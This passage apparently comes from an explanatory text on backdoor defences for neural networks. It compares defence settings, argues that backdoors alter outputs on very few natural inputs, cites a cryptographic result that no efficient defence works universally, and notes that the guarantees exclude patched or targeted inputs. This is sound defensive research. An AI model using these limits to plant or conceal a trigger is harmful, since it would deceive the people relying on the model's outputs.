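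| Access to the model | Questions only | The model's code as well |
| Correctly labelled examples | Some methods use them | None |
| Aim | An answer that the backdoor cannot influence | The answer of the original model |

For a neural network with a VC dimension of a million, the attacker would have to change the network's output on fewer than one input in a million. A real backdoor may well meet that condition, because hardly any natural photographs contain the trigger. But the defender would need millions of examples and a practical way to learn from them. Christiano and colleagues also show that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for every rule that a reasonably small program can compute.

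Their guarantee also applies only to an input drawn at random from the population, so it does not cover a photograph that someone has added a patch to or a patient whom the supplier has singled out.
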